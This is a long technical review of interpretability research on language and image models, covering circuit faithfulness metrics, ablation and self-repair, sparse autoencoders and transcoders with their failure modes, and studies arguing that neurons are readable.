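In a summary of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the researchers say their results cast some doubt on most other methods of finding circuits. They consider it very unlikely that circuits found with learned on/off switches would survive an adversarial test. But they tested a dense model, so their results don't show how OpenAI's sparse circuits would do. If sparse models have fewer paths that can interfere with each other, their circuits might hold up better.

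### The method helps define the circuit

A circuit's score depends on choices that researchers often treat as details. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, re-examined a well-known circuit in the language model GPT-2. It completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", where the answer is "Mary". The usual measure is

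faithfulness = (circuit's score for the right name − its score for the wrong one) / (the same difference in the full model) × 100%.

The circuit's discoverers had reported a score of 87%. Miller and colleagues varied the test in three ways. Ablating the connections outside the circuit instead of whole nodes raised the score substantially. Substituting values from another sentence instead of averages lowered it, and so did ablating at every word instead of only at the positions the circuit specified. Some combinations gave scores above 100%. Others gave scores below 0%, which means that the circuit assigned the wrong name a higher probability than the right one. The version that best matched the original claim had a median well over 100%, so the circuit typically favored the right name by a wider margin than the full model did.

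The result even depends on whether the percentage is calculated before or after averaging. Suppose the full model's lead for the right name is 10 points on one sentence and 0.1 on another, while the circuit's is 8 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average lead by the model's gives 89%, but calculating a percentage for each sentence and then averaging gives 540%. An average can also hide large errors in opposite directions. Miller and colleagues found that the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

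One paper argues that the best circuit for a task can't be defined without specifying the ablation method. Its example is a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, so its workings are known. The model calculates what share of the characters so far are "x", and one of its connections supplies only the position of each character. Zero ablation removes the position information, so the connection counts as part of the circuit. Substituting values from another input leaves the position unchanged, so under that method the connection doesn't count. When the researchers judged three circuit-finding algorithms against the circuit that matched the algorithms' own ablation method, all three recovered it perfectly.

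The choice between zero and mean ablation is therefore partly a choice about what to explain. Drori usually got smaller circuits with zero ablation, although one might expect larger ones because it also removes whatever is the same across the reference texts. This is another reason not to treat a circuit's small size as evidence that it is faithful.

### Sparse attention in existing models

Sparse training takes a lot of compute, which has led other researchers to add sparsity to models that are already trained. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, limited the attention links through which one token passes information to another. Each possible link gets a gate that is either open or closed. A gate that only weakened a link would still let information through, as weak activations did in SoLU models. Further training then closes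 as many gates as possible while keeping the loss near its original value.

In a 7-billion-parameter model, 0.44% of the links stayed open, and the loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. In GPT-2, 0.22% stayed open. The circuits that explained 90% of the model's preference for the right answer had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer attention heads than those in the original models, and 5 to 97 times fewer connections. On a letter-sequence copying task, for example, GPT-2's circuit had 9 heads instead of 61.

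Draye and colleagues tried both zero and mean ablation on each model and reported whichever gave the smaller circuit, so these figures depend on the ablation method, as just described. They warn against treating sparse circuits as complete explanations. Their constraint covers only attention, and the MLP layers could have taken over some of the computation that the closed links used to do. The loss barely changed, which is equally compatible with the closed links having been redundant. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to compare what the MLP layers compute before and after the extra training.

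### Explaining one weight at a time

A circuit describes a model's behaviour on one task, and the same weight may do something else on other text. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) ask, without choosing a task, whether a short rule can describe when a single weight matters anywhere in text like the model's training data.

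The researchers set one weight to zero and find the places in the text where the model's predictions change most. A language model reads those places and writes a short computer function to identify them, for instance "the current word is *import* or *from*". It gets up to 100 attempts. A function passes if restoring the weight only where the function applies undoes at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it only where the function doesn't apply undoes at most 25%. The function must also apply to no more than half of the text, which rules out the trivial answer "always".

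They tested samples of nonzero weights from OpenAI's sparse model, from Drori's sparse and dense models, and from Pythia-70m, a standard dense model.

| Model | Weights that pass on one new text sample | Weights that pass reliably on ten |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, sparse | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 5.0% | 0.4% |

An earlier summary, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives only the results of the looser test, which are 17% to 35% for sparse models and 5% to 9% for dense ones. The stricter test lowers all the figures but increases the sparse models' proportional advantage. About a quarter of the weights with the largest effects in the sparse models pass the stricter test.

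Drori's sparse and dense models are the most useful comparison here because they share an architecture. The circuits pruned from them misdescribed the models, but individual weights in the sparse model were about six times as likely as those in the dense model to have a reliable explanation. Sparse training can therefore make a model more readable even when pruning describes it inaccurately. Most of the sparse model's nonzero weights still lack a reliable explanation, so the study can't rule out hidden computation in the model.

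Some explanations may be missing because the functions are too limited to express them. One weight in OpenAI's string-closing circuit matters only at certain points inside an open string. The best function limited to the current token scored −0.98, below the passing mark of 0.75, but one that could look back eight tokens scored 0.83. Functions of this kind still can't express, for example, whether a phrase refers to a person.

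The study also found detail that neuron labels leave out. One neuron in the OpenAI model responds to numbers and could fairly be labeled "detects digits", but its nine input weights have separate roles. Some matter for one-digit numbers and others for two-digit or three-digit ones.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim stress that their functions show when a weight matters but not what it computes. Removing weights one at a time can also make a weight look unimportant when another weight can compensate for its removal.

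## Ablation experiments: whether units with a clear meaning matter to the network

A unit can have a clear meaning and still have little effect on the network's output. Researchers first tested this in ordinary image classifiers by measuring how closely each unit tracked one class of image and then ablating the unit. These classifiers apply each detector at every position in an image, and the studies count all of a detector's values as one unit.

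### Class selectivity and single-unit ablation

The usual measure is class selectivity:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest).

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average over all other classes. A unit that averages 0.9 on blackbirds and 0.1 on other species has a selectivity of (0.9 − 0.1)/(0.9 + 0.1) = 0.8. Selectivity is 0 if the unit responds equally to every class and 1 if it responds to only one.

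Class selectivity is an imperfect measure of whether a unit has a clear meaning. Suppose five of ten object classes have wheels, and a unit outputs 1 for those five and 0 for the rest. The unit detects wheels perfectly, but its selectivity is only (1 − 0.44)/(1 + 0.44) = 0.38. Another unit could score highly by responding to unrelated shapes and backgrounds that happen to occur together in one class. Results about selective units therefore apply only partly to units with a clear meaning.

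Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, set single units to zero in three image classifiers and measured how much the loss rose. On handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity for a class and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. On CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less, mainly in the early layers. Selective units were no more important than others in a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, a large set of photographs. Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective units could be misleading about how a network works, but noted that they had not tested units that respond to features rather than classes.

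An average over all classes can also hide a large effect on a few of them. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, trained a network to recognise 365 types of place. Removing a unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and 15 on bedrooms. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points, which is only 0.14 points when averaged over 365 classes. Removing any one of more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

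Each class had only 200 test images, so the worst loss among 365 classes will sometimes be large by chance. As a control, Zhou and colleagues ablated random combinations of units, which did less damage to any one class than ablating single units. A simple classifier, given how well each unit matched labelled visual concepts, correctly predicted the worst-affected class 39% of the time in networks it had not been fitted to. Ablating more selective units also tended to do more damage to the worst-affected class.

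The same study contains a hint that computation can move between layers. Zhou and colleagues retrained the network with dropout, switching off a random half of the last convolutional layer's units at each training step. Class information spread across that layer, so each unit mattered less to any one class, and fewer units matched a human concept. Single units in the layer below became more important to particular classes, which Zhou and colleagues describe as compensation. But dropout is not an interpretability constraint, and a change in how much single units matter does not show that a particular computation moved.

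Redundancy can also make selective units look unimportant. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes a study by Amjad and colleagues, whose results agreed with those of Morcos and colleagues when they removed single units but showed selectivity to be mildly beneficial when they removed several together. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports that some features are represented in more than one unit.

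### Training networks to be more or less selective

Ablation shows what happens when a finished network loses a unit it was trained with, but not whether the network needed to learn such units in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, therefore controlled selectivity during training. Their networks minimise

(loss on the answer) − α × (mean selectivity).

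The mean is taken over the units in each hidden layer and then over the layers. A negative α pushes selectivity down and a positive α pushes it up. Twenty networks were trained at each setting. The table shows results for ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs of 200 kinds of object.

| α | Mean selectivity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no pressure) | 0.35 | 51.6% |
| −1 | 0.22 | 53.6% |
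| −3 | 0.12 | No reliable difference from α = 0 |

Reducing selectivity improved accuracy by two points, and cutting it to a third of its original level did not lower accuracy. Accuracy fell once selectivity dropped below about 0.10. ResNet20, a smaller network, lost no accuracy on CIFAR-10 when selectivity was reduced 2.5-fold, and only about two points when it was reduced 20-fold, almost to zero. The published version, Leavitt and Morcos (2021), also reports an accuracy gain of over one point for ResNet50.

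Raising selectivity lowered accuracy even at the weakest setting. ResNet18's accuracy fell to about 25% at α = 5. ResNet20's accuracy declined similarly. Many of its units had stopped responding to any image, but this could not fully explain the decline, which remained when Leavitt and Morcos switched to an activation function that prevents the problem.

Raising selectivity is closer to an interpretability constraint, since it makes each unit stand for one class. It was raised in every hidden layer, so computation that mixes classes had few places to go, which may be why accuracy fell so much. However, classes are poor meanings for units in early layers, where edges and textures are useful for many classes. A constraint with better-chosen meanings might reduce accuracy less.

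### Checking whether selectivity had only rotated

A network penalized for selectivity in single units could keep selective signals in combinations of units. Suppose a layer has three units for three species, and each unit outputs 0 for a different species and 1 for the other two. Every unit's selectivity is (1 − 0.5)/(1 + 0.5) = 0.33. Adding two thirds of the second unit to two thirds of the third and subtracting one third of the first gives 1.33 for the species on which the first unit outputs 0, and 0.33 for the others. Subtracting the minimum leaves 1 and 0, a selectivity of 1. Doing the same for each species amounts to rotating the layer, so the penalty would have missed three perfectly selective signals.

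Leavitt and Morcos tested for this by calculating how selective a layer could become if they rotated it:

1. An optimisation algorithm searches for the rotation of the layer that gives the highest mean selectivity on one set of images.
2. The researchers apply that rotation to the layer's values on new images and shift each resulting value so that its minimum is zero.
3. They compare the selectivity after rotation with the same figure for networks trained without the penalty.

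This upper bound fell as the penalty grew, in both ResNet18 and ResNet20. If the penalty had only rotated selectivity out of individual units and into combinations of them, the bound would have stayed the same. The penalty had therefore reduced selectivity in combinations of units too.

The exceptions were the last two convolutional layers, whose bound hardly changed at any penalty strength. Leavitt and Morcos suggest that being so close to the output may offset the penalty. If the units in those layers became less selective, as units did on average across the network, rotation could explain this result.

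They also used canonical correlation analysis, which gives a distance of zero between two layers if one is a rotation of the other. They measured 190 distances between pairs of penalised networks as a baseline for how much training runs differ, then 400 distances between penalised and unpenalised networks. The distances in the second group were reliably greater at every setting except the weakest penalty on ResNet18. Rotation alone therefore can't account for the change, although a greater distance doesn't by itself show that selectivity was lost.

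Both checks cover only linear combinations. The penalised networks still classified images well, so their layers must have kept information about the classes in a less selective form. The search may also miss the best rotation, which would make the true bound higher than the measured one.

The design is still a good template for studying relocation, because it tests for the suppressed property both in individual units and in combinations of them, and includes an unconstrained network for comparison. Researchers could adapt it to other constraints by replacing class selectivity with, for example, a score for how well a value tracks wing colour.

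### Selective units early in training

If networks can do without selective units, why they learn them is a puzzle. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) tracked ResNet-50 over 90 epochs (passes through the ImageNet training images). Selectivity rose sharply in the first epoch, then fell over the next few in the early and middle layers.

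Ablating selective units in those layers did more damage during the first epochs than later, though ablating random units did even more. A strong penalty on selectivity lowered the network's accuracy throughout training if it was applied from the start, but made little difference if it began after the first epoch. When the researchers lifted an early penalty after a few epochs, the network took more than 20 further epochs to recover.

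Ranadive and colleagues conclude that the selective units in the early and middle layers of a trained network are left over from early training. They suspect that such units provide a crude shortcut while the network is still nearly linear. A readable unit may therefore reflect something the network no longer needs. But selective units in the last group of layers remained important throughout. The penalty didn't apply to that group, so those layers could still separate the classes while selectivity fell in the earlier ones.

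### Self-repair in language models

Removing one part of a language model can change what later parts do, and these changes may make up for the loss. Researchers call this self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found it in *The Hydra Effect* (2023) by comparing two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the score of the most likely next token. The total effect is how much that score changes when the layer is ablated and all later layers can respond. The total effect should usually be at least as large as the direct effect, since ablation also deprives later layers of information they use.

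McGrath and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,209 factual prompts, replacing a layer's output with its output on a different prompt. The top token's score usually fell by less than the layer had directly contributed to it. When they replaced the output of attention layers in the middle of the model, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost score. Some of this came from another attention layer that contributed more than before. The rest came from late MLP layers that normally lower the top token's score and now lowered it less. Dropout can't explain the effect, because the model was trained without it.

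*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) extended the experiments to single attention heads and ordinary text. It defines self-repair as the change in the correct token's score minus the change in the head's direct effect. If ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5 but the score falls by only 0.2, the repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Repair was common in later layers of several models, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the original effect, so ablating the head raised the correct token's score.

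Part of the repair comes from the final LayerNorm, which amplifies what remains when removing a head shrinks the hidden state, as it may have done in Drori's pruned circuits. If S is LayerNorm's divisor before ablation and S′ the divisor after it, then in the simplest case, with no later layers to respond,

change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in direct effect.

With an original score of 15, a direct effect of 0.5 and S/S′ = 1.02, the score changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the 0.51 loss, although no other part of the network has taken over the head's function. Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat this as a rough figure.

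Single neurons can also help compensate for an ablated attention head. When one late head in Llama-7B was ablated, the neuron that compensated most made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. Such neurons had often been lowering the correct token's score, and lowered it less after the ablation. The neurons that did this varied between prompts.

### Backups and counterweights

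Ablating a unit from an otherwise intact model may not show whether the unit is unused or a backup. Suppose unit A adds 1 to the right answer's score, unit B adds 1 only when A is inactive, and unit C never adds anything. Ablating B alone or C alone changes nothing. But if a researcher ablates A first, ablating B lowers the score by 1, while ablating C still changes nothing.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved that measurements of single units in the intact model can't always tell these cases apart. Their method ablates each candidate twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a chosen set of parts, and ranks candidates by how much the effect grows.

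The researchers tested the method on the GPT-2 circuit that completes sentences such as the one about John and Mary. Removing the circuit's three main name-copying heads reduced the right name's lead of 2.57 by only 0.28. Removing them together with eight known backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. The method identified the backups with an AUC of 0.941, versus 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. When the researchers first removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the AUC fell to 0.40, so the result depended on which heads were missing.

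Gong and colleagues also removed the main heads while keeping the outputs of the heads their method had selected at their usual values. The right name's lead then fell sharply, which shows that changes in the selected heads had been compensating for the removal. This step can distinguish a backup from a duplicate, because a duplicate already does the same work and holding it at its usual output would make no difference. However, the method requires researchers to know the main heads in advance.

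Self-repair can happen without a backup when another unit counteracts the ablated one. Suppose unit A adds 1 to the score and another unit subtracts 0.7 whenever A is active. Ablating A lowers the score by only 0.3, because the other unit also stops subtracting. This small effect is accurate, since A's net contribution was 0.3.

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) weakened a signal in steps to distinguish a backup that switches on from a counterweight. A backup should do nothing until the signal is weak enough, whereas a counterweight should change in proportion to the signal. They had four language models judge whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the effect on the verdict. The researchers then weakened, cancelled and reversed the signal in those neurons.

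Of 81 neurons and other directions that could respond, 68 had a reliable, roughly proportional response. Of these, 52 acted as counterweights to the signal and 16 reinforced it. Lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the responses at intermediate strengths with a median error of 9% of each response's range. The researchers chose all 81 for weights that promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so these proportions may not hold elsewhere. Their claim that standing opposition explains self-repair in general therefore goes beyond what they tested.

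*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) gives backups a larger role. After ten attention heads were removed from GPT-2 XL, repair restored 0.97 points of the score, and the paper attributes 0.51 of those points to a backup response. But that figure includes every change outside the removed heads and the known suppressing heads, so it may include the effects of suppressing components that nobody has identified. Repair also occurred when the researchers stored weights less precisely instead of zeroing heads, so it isn't only a side effect of zero ablation.

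Parts of a network also often oppose each other when nothing has been removed. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that, in five of seven families of language models, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions was about −0.2, which means that the later contribution cancels about a fifth of the earlier one if the two are equally large. GPT-2 lacks this pattern but still repairs itself, so layer-to-layer correction can't fully explain self-repair.

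### Interpreting a null result

When ablating a readable unit changes little, each possible explanation calls for a different follow-up test:

| Possible explanation | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| The damage is limited to a few classes | Accuracy falls sharply on those classes |
| Another unit duplicates the work | Removing both does far more damage than removing either, even though the other unit's output doesn't change when the first is removed |
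| A backup takes over | Holding the backup at its usual output restores the damage, and the backup responds only when the signal is weak |
| A counterweight relaxes | Its opposition shrinks in proportion as the signal weakens |
| LayerNorm amplifies what remains | Fixing the normalisation factor restores the damage |
| The network doesn't use the unit | Ablation has no effect on any class, even after removing possible substitutes |

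Duplicates, backups and counterweights all occur in networks without interpretability constraints, so finding one in a constrained network can be evidence that the reasoning has moved only if the same tests are run on an unconstrained counterpart.

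## The comparison case: readable units in models trained without constraints

A constraint on units is worth imposing only if it reveals more than people could learn from an ordinary model. Researchers can read an ordinary model by training a second model to translate its internal values into readable units, or by studying its neurons directly. In recent years many chose the first method because they thought neurons were too tangled to study. In several studies from late 2026, researchers argue that this was a mistake.

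### Putting the penalty on a second model

The usual translator is a sparse autoencoder (SAE). It rebuilds a list of numbers from a middle layer, as a VAE does, but its middle layer is much larger than its input, often 32 times as large. Each unit in that layer is called a latent, and a penalty keeps most latents at zero. If *x* is the list of numbers at one point in a language model, the SAE approximates it as

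x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m + b,

where zⱼ is the activation of latent *j*, dⱼ is a fixed direction that the SAE learns for it, and b is a constant. Standard training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × Σⱼ |zⱼ|.

If the model stores features in superposition, researchers hope that each direction will match one feature.

A transcoder describes what a layer does rather than what it contains. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) trained a transcoder to predict an MLP layer's output from the same input. The transcoder is wider than the original layer, and few of its units are active at a time.

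Training an SAE or a transcoder doesn't change the language model, so the penalty can't move the model's computation elsewhere, but the description can leave some of that computation out. The part of *x* that an SAE fails to rebuild is its reconstruction error. When researchers trace a circuit through latents, they often add this error as an extra node to keep the model's output correct. The node works like a side channel, but in the description rather than the model. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counts such uninterpretable error terms among the drawbacks of SAEs.

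The error can be large. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time usually made a language model predict only as well as one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the compute. Common scores can make such a drop look small. Suppose a model's loss is 2.0 nats normally, 2.2 with the SAE inserted, and 10 with the layer's values set to zero. The SAE has "recovered" 97.5% of the loss, but by the rough scale used earlier for the SoLU models, the 0.2-nat increase is more than the difference between a model and one half its size.

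Better designs reduce the problem. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) reports that "skip transcoders" have a better trade-off between readability and lost performance. These add a linear path from the layer's input to its output. The path has no sparse latents, so it is another side channel in the description, although a fairly simple one.

### A "starts with S" latent that ignores "short"

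Even an SAE with no reconstruction error can mislead. Suppose a model represents the word "short" as s + t, where s is the direction for "starts with S", t stands for everything else about the word, and the two are perpendicular and of length 1. An SAE can rebuild this sum in at least two ways:

| Solution | Latents active on "short" | Sparsity cost |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | "Starts with S" at 1 and "short" at 1 | 2 |
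| Absorbing | "Short" alone at 1.41, with direction (s + t)/√2 | 1.41 |

Both solutions are exact, but the absorbing one has a lower loss, so training favours it. The "starts with S" latent still responds to "snake" and "sugar", and anyone who looks at the examples that activate it most strongly will find the label convincing.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, called this "feature absorption". They proved that absorption lowers the SAE's loss in a setup where one feature occurs only together with another, as "short" occurs only with "starts with S". They also found it in an SAE for the language model Gemma-2-2B. One latent detected words starting with S with an F1 score of 0.81, where 1 would mean no false alarms and no misses. It did not activate on "short", but another latent that responds to variants of that word did.

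The "short" latent's direction matched "starts with S" only about a fifth as well as the main latent's, but the latent was about five times as active on the word "short", so it added a similar amount of S information. Ablating it damaged the model's ability to name the first letter far more than ablating any other latent. After Chanin and colleagues removed the S component from its direction, ablating the latent no longer had a significant effect. The first-letter information had therefore passed through a latent that someone would label "short".

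They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds that others had released. It was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. Their count is probably too low, because it includes only cases where the main latent is completely inactive and one other latent has by far the largest effect.

Absorption resembles relocation, but it changes only how the model's representations are described. The language model still represents the first letter of "short", and a linear probe can find it. The practical risk is still the same as with a leaky concept unit. An auditor who relies on a "deception" latent can't conclude that the model has no information about deception just because the latent is inactive.

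### Right outputs by a different method

A transcoder can also match a layer's outputs without computing them as the layer does. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) shows this with a layer that takes the absolute value of each input separately. On ordinary data, the transcoder learned the layer's real method, with one latent for positive and one for negative values of each input. Olah then made a single data point, with 1 in the first three places and 0 elsewhere, appear in 5% of the examples. The transcoder learned a latent for that point that produced all three outputs at once. The sparsity penalty favors this over activating three latents, but the original layer processes that point like any other.

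The difference shows when the input changes slightly. Suppose the new latent is the only one active near the repeated point, and its value is the sum of the first three inputs minus 2. At (1, 1, 1) it correctly outputs 1 in each place. At (0.9, 1, 1) it outputs 0.9 in all three places, while the real layer changes only the first output. Olah largely removed the problem by also training the transcoder to respond to small input changes as the layer does. He presents the work as preliminary, and it covers only a toy problem.

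Cross-layer transcoders can diverge more because each latent can contribute to the output of its own layer and every later layer. Researchers introduced this design so that a feature built up over several layers would appear only once in a circuit diagram. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows that common sparsity penalties can also reward these transcoders for skipping intermediate steps.

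Suppose a model works out in an early layer that Dallas is in Texas, and a later layer uses "Texas" to produce its capital, "Austin". A cross-layer transcoder could represent both steps with a single "Dallas" latent that writes "Texas" into the early layer's output and "Austin" into the later one's. Both outputs would be right, with one latent active instead of two. If the penalty is based on the length of all of a latent's outputs joined into one vector, and each output has length 1, the penalty is √2 (about 1.41) for the single latent and 2 for two separate latents. The diagram then shows an arrow from "Dallas" straight to "Austin", and a reader would conclude that the model had memorised the answer, even though it had reasoned in two steps.

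The paper found this kind of rewriting in a small logical network whose workings were known. Its evidence for real language models is weaker. Cross-layer and single-layer transcoders sometimes gave sharply different accounts of the same behaviour, but the correct account isn't known, so the disagreement alone cannot show which one is wrong.

### Good scores from random parts

Nobody has a list of the true features in a language model, so researchers judge SAEs by indirect scores. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested those scores on artificial data. They built lists of 100 numbers, each combining about 20 of 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, four SAE designs each accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the fourth 43%.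 Almost all the features they found were among the most common. These SAEs would therefore be least useful to an auditor looking for rare behaviour.

They then trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with some parts kept at or near their random starting values. One version fixed the latents' directions, another let those directions move only slightly, and a third fixed which patterns activate each latent.

| Measure | Fully trained SAE | Partly random SAE |
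|---|---|---|
| Variation explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Readability, scored automatically | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting concepts from a few latents | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted edits | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The partly random SAEs still learned a good deal. In the second version, each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, but it could still reach 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that starting point. So the results show that these scores hardly distinguish an SAE that could choose its directions and activation patterns from one that mostly couldn't, but they don't show that a fully trained SAE has learned nothing.

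In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) went further and randomised the language model itself. They trained SAEs on models from the Pythia family, had another language model describe the latents, and tested whether the descriptions could be used to identify the tokens that activated each latent. Scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped in the largest model, which had 6.9 billion parameters, but differed more in small models.

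SAE latents from a random network can have accurate descriptions because the network still turns the same word into similar numbers each time. For example, an SAE can find a latent that responds to "the". The label "responds to 'the'" is correct, but it describes the text rather than anything the network has learned. When Heap and colleagues gave every occurrence of a word a new random vector, the scores for the descriptions fell to near chance.

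One measure did separate trained from random models, namely the range of tokens each latent responded to. In trained models this range widened in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while in random models latents responded to only one or a few tokens at every depth.

Other methods have the same weakness. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out that probes and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of random networks. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and the standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to test each explanation against explicit alternatives. For a readable unit, that means applying the same labelling procedure to random directions and random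 networks before trusting the label.

### Neurons after a second look

Arora and colleagues compared neurons with SAE latents on a grammatical task in which Llama 3.1 8B must choose the right verb form after phrases such as "The secretaries near the cars". A circuit of about 200 neurons reproduced the model's preference almost completely, and ablating those neurons almost eliminated it. Circuits made of latents were no smaller. SAEs had done better in earlier comparisons partly because those comparisons used the MLP layer's output, where the second set of weights has already mixed the neurons together. Circuits built from the neurons' own values were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from that output. But the researchers replaced everything outside the circuit with its average value at once, so errors that cancelled out could make some neurons look unnecessary.

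In October 2026, Cammarata made a much broader claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He works at the interpretability company Goodfire and had helped produce some of the best-known evidence for polysemantic units. Much of that evidence came from the image network InceptionV1, where almost no neuron in the last layer had seemed readable. Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with architectural changes that others had introduced to help deep layers learn. After this, 99% to 100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret.

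Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest versions stood for coarser concepts. A small network had one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger networks had separate neurons for specific kinds. If lack of space forced networks to pack unrelated things together, the smallest versions should have had the most confusing neurons, but they did not. He concludes that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1, which had looked tangled because of poorly designed later layers and weak tools.

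His evidence on language models is less firm. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. He estimates that about 90% of these halves have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. A 2023 project he started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Both the models and the tools have changed since then, so the comparison cannot show how much of the increase is due to each.

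The percentages also depend on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself". He sees one job that grew in steps, but someone who looked only at the finished neuron might see two unrelated ones. The percentages also depend on how weak an activation the auditor ignores. Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis and warns against relying on a single score.

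### Testing descriptions of neurons

Goodfire's companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports more direct tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. When the researchers kept only the strongest 7.8% of neuron activations in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero, the loss rose by 2.9%.

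This is close to the test that the SoLU study lacked, because it measures how much a network depends on weak activations that readers tend to ignore. That dependence is small but not zero. If the original loss were 2 nats, a 2.9% rise would be 0.058 nats, which on the rough SoLU scale is like making the model about a quarter smaller. An average over ordinary text could also hide a large effect on rare inputs.

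Tigges and colleagues then had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them. A separate model used each description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time. This test was fairly easy because the comparison passages were random text, and even a vague label such as "boats" would rule out most of them. In a harder test, the researchers ablated a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired, which a label that merely sounded right would be unlikely to do.

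They also included random directions as a baseline when they analysed what neurons do in circuits. The random-network results make this control necessary, because a neuron is a special unit only if an arbitrary mixture of neurons is harder to describe. Tigges and colleagues still accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic, such as a neuron for Colorado that occasionally plays a separate role involving tornadoes.

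A reply from late November questions how far the sparsity result extends. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 open models and measured how many neurons each must keep per token to hold the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number:

| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion parameters | 14,000 to 286,000 |
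| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, still far above Goodfire's 7.8%. Part of the difference is that Goodfire's figure excludes the neurons in its model's shared expert, which processes every token and which the researchers left intact. Including them raises the share kept to about 18%. Even if every neuron had a perfect description, a person could not read 286,000 descriptions for each token, so someone would still have to find the few neurons that matter to a given decision.

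The choice of text is another limit. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) would like to see the methods tried on gibberish, attempts to trick a model into misbehaving, and patterns the model must learn from the prompt. A description that works on ordinary text could fail in these cases, where people would most want to know what a model is doing.

### Judging a neuron by what it adds

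Researchers usually label a neuron by the inputs that activate it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic, instead examines the neuron's output. An MLP neuron always adds the same vector to the hidden state, multiplied by its activation. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds both to text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and to questions about who wrote the fourth Gospel. These inputs seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the token "John" more likely.

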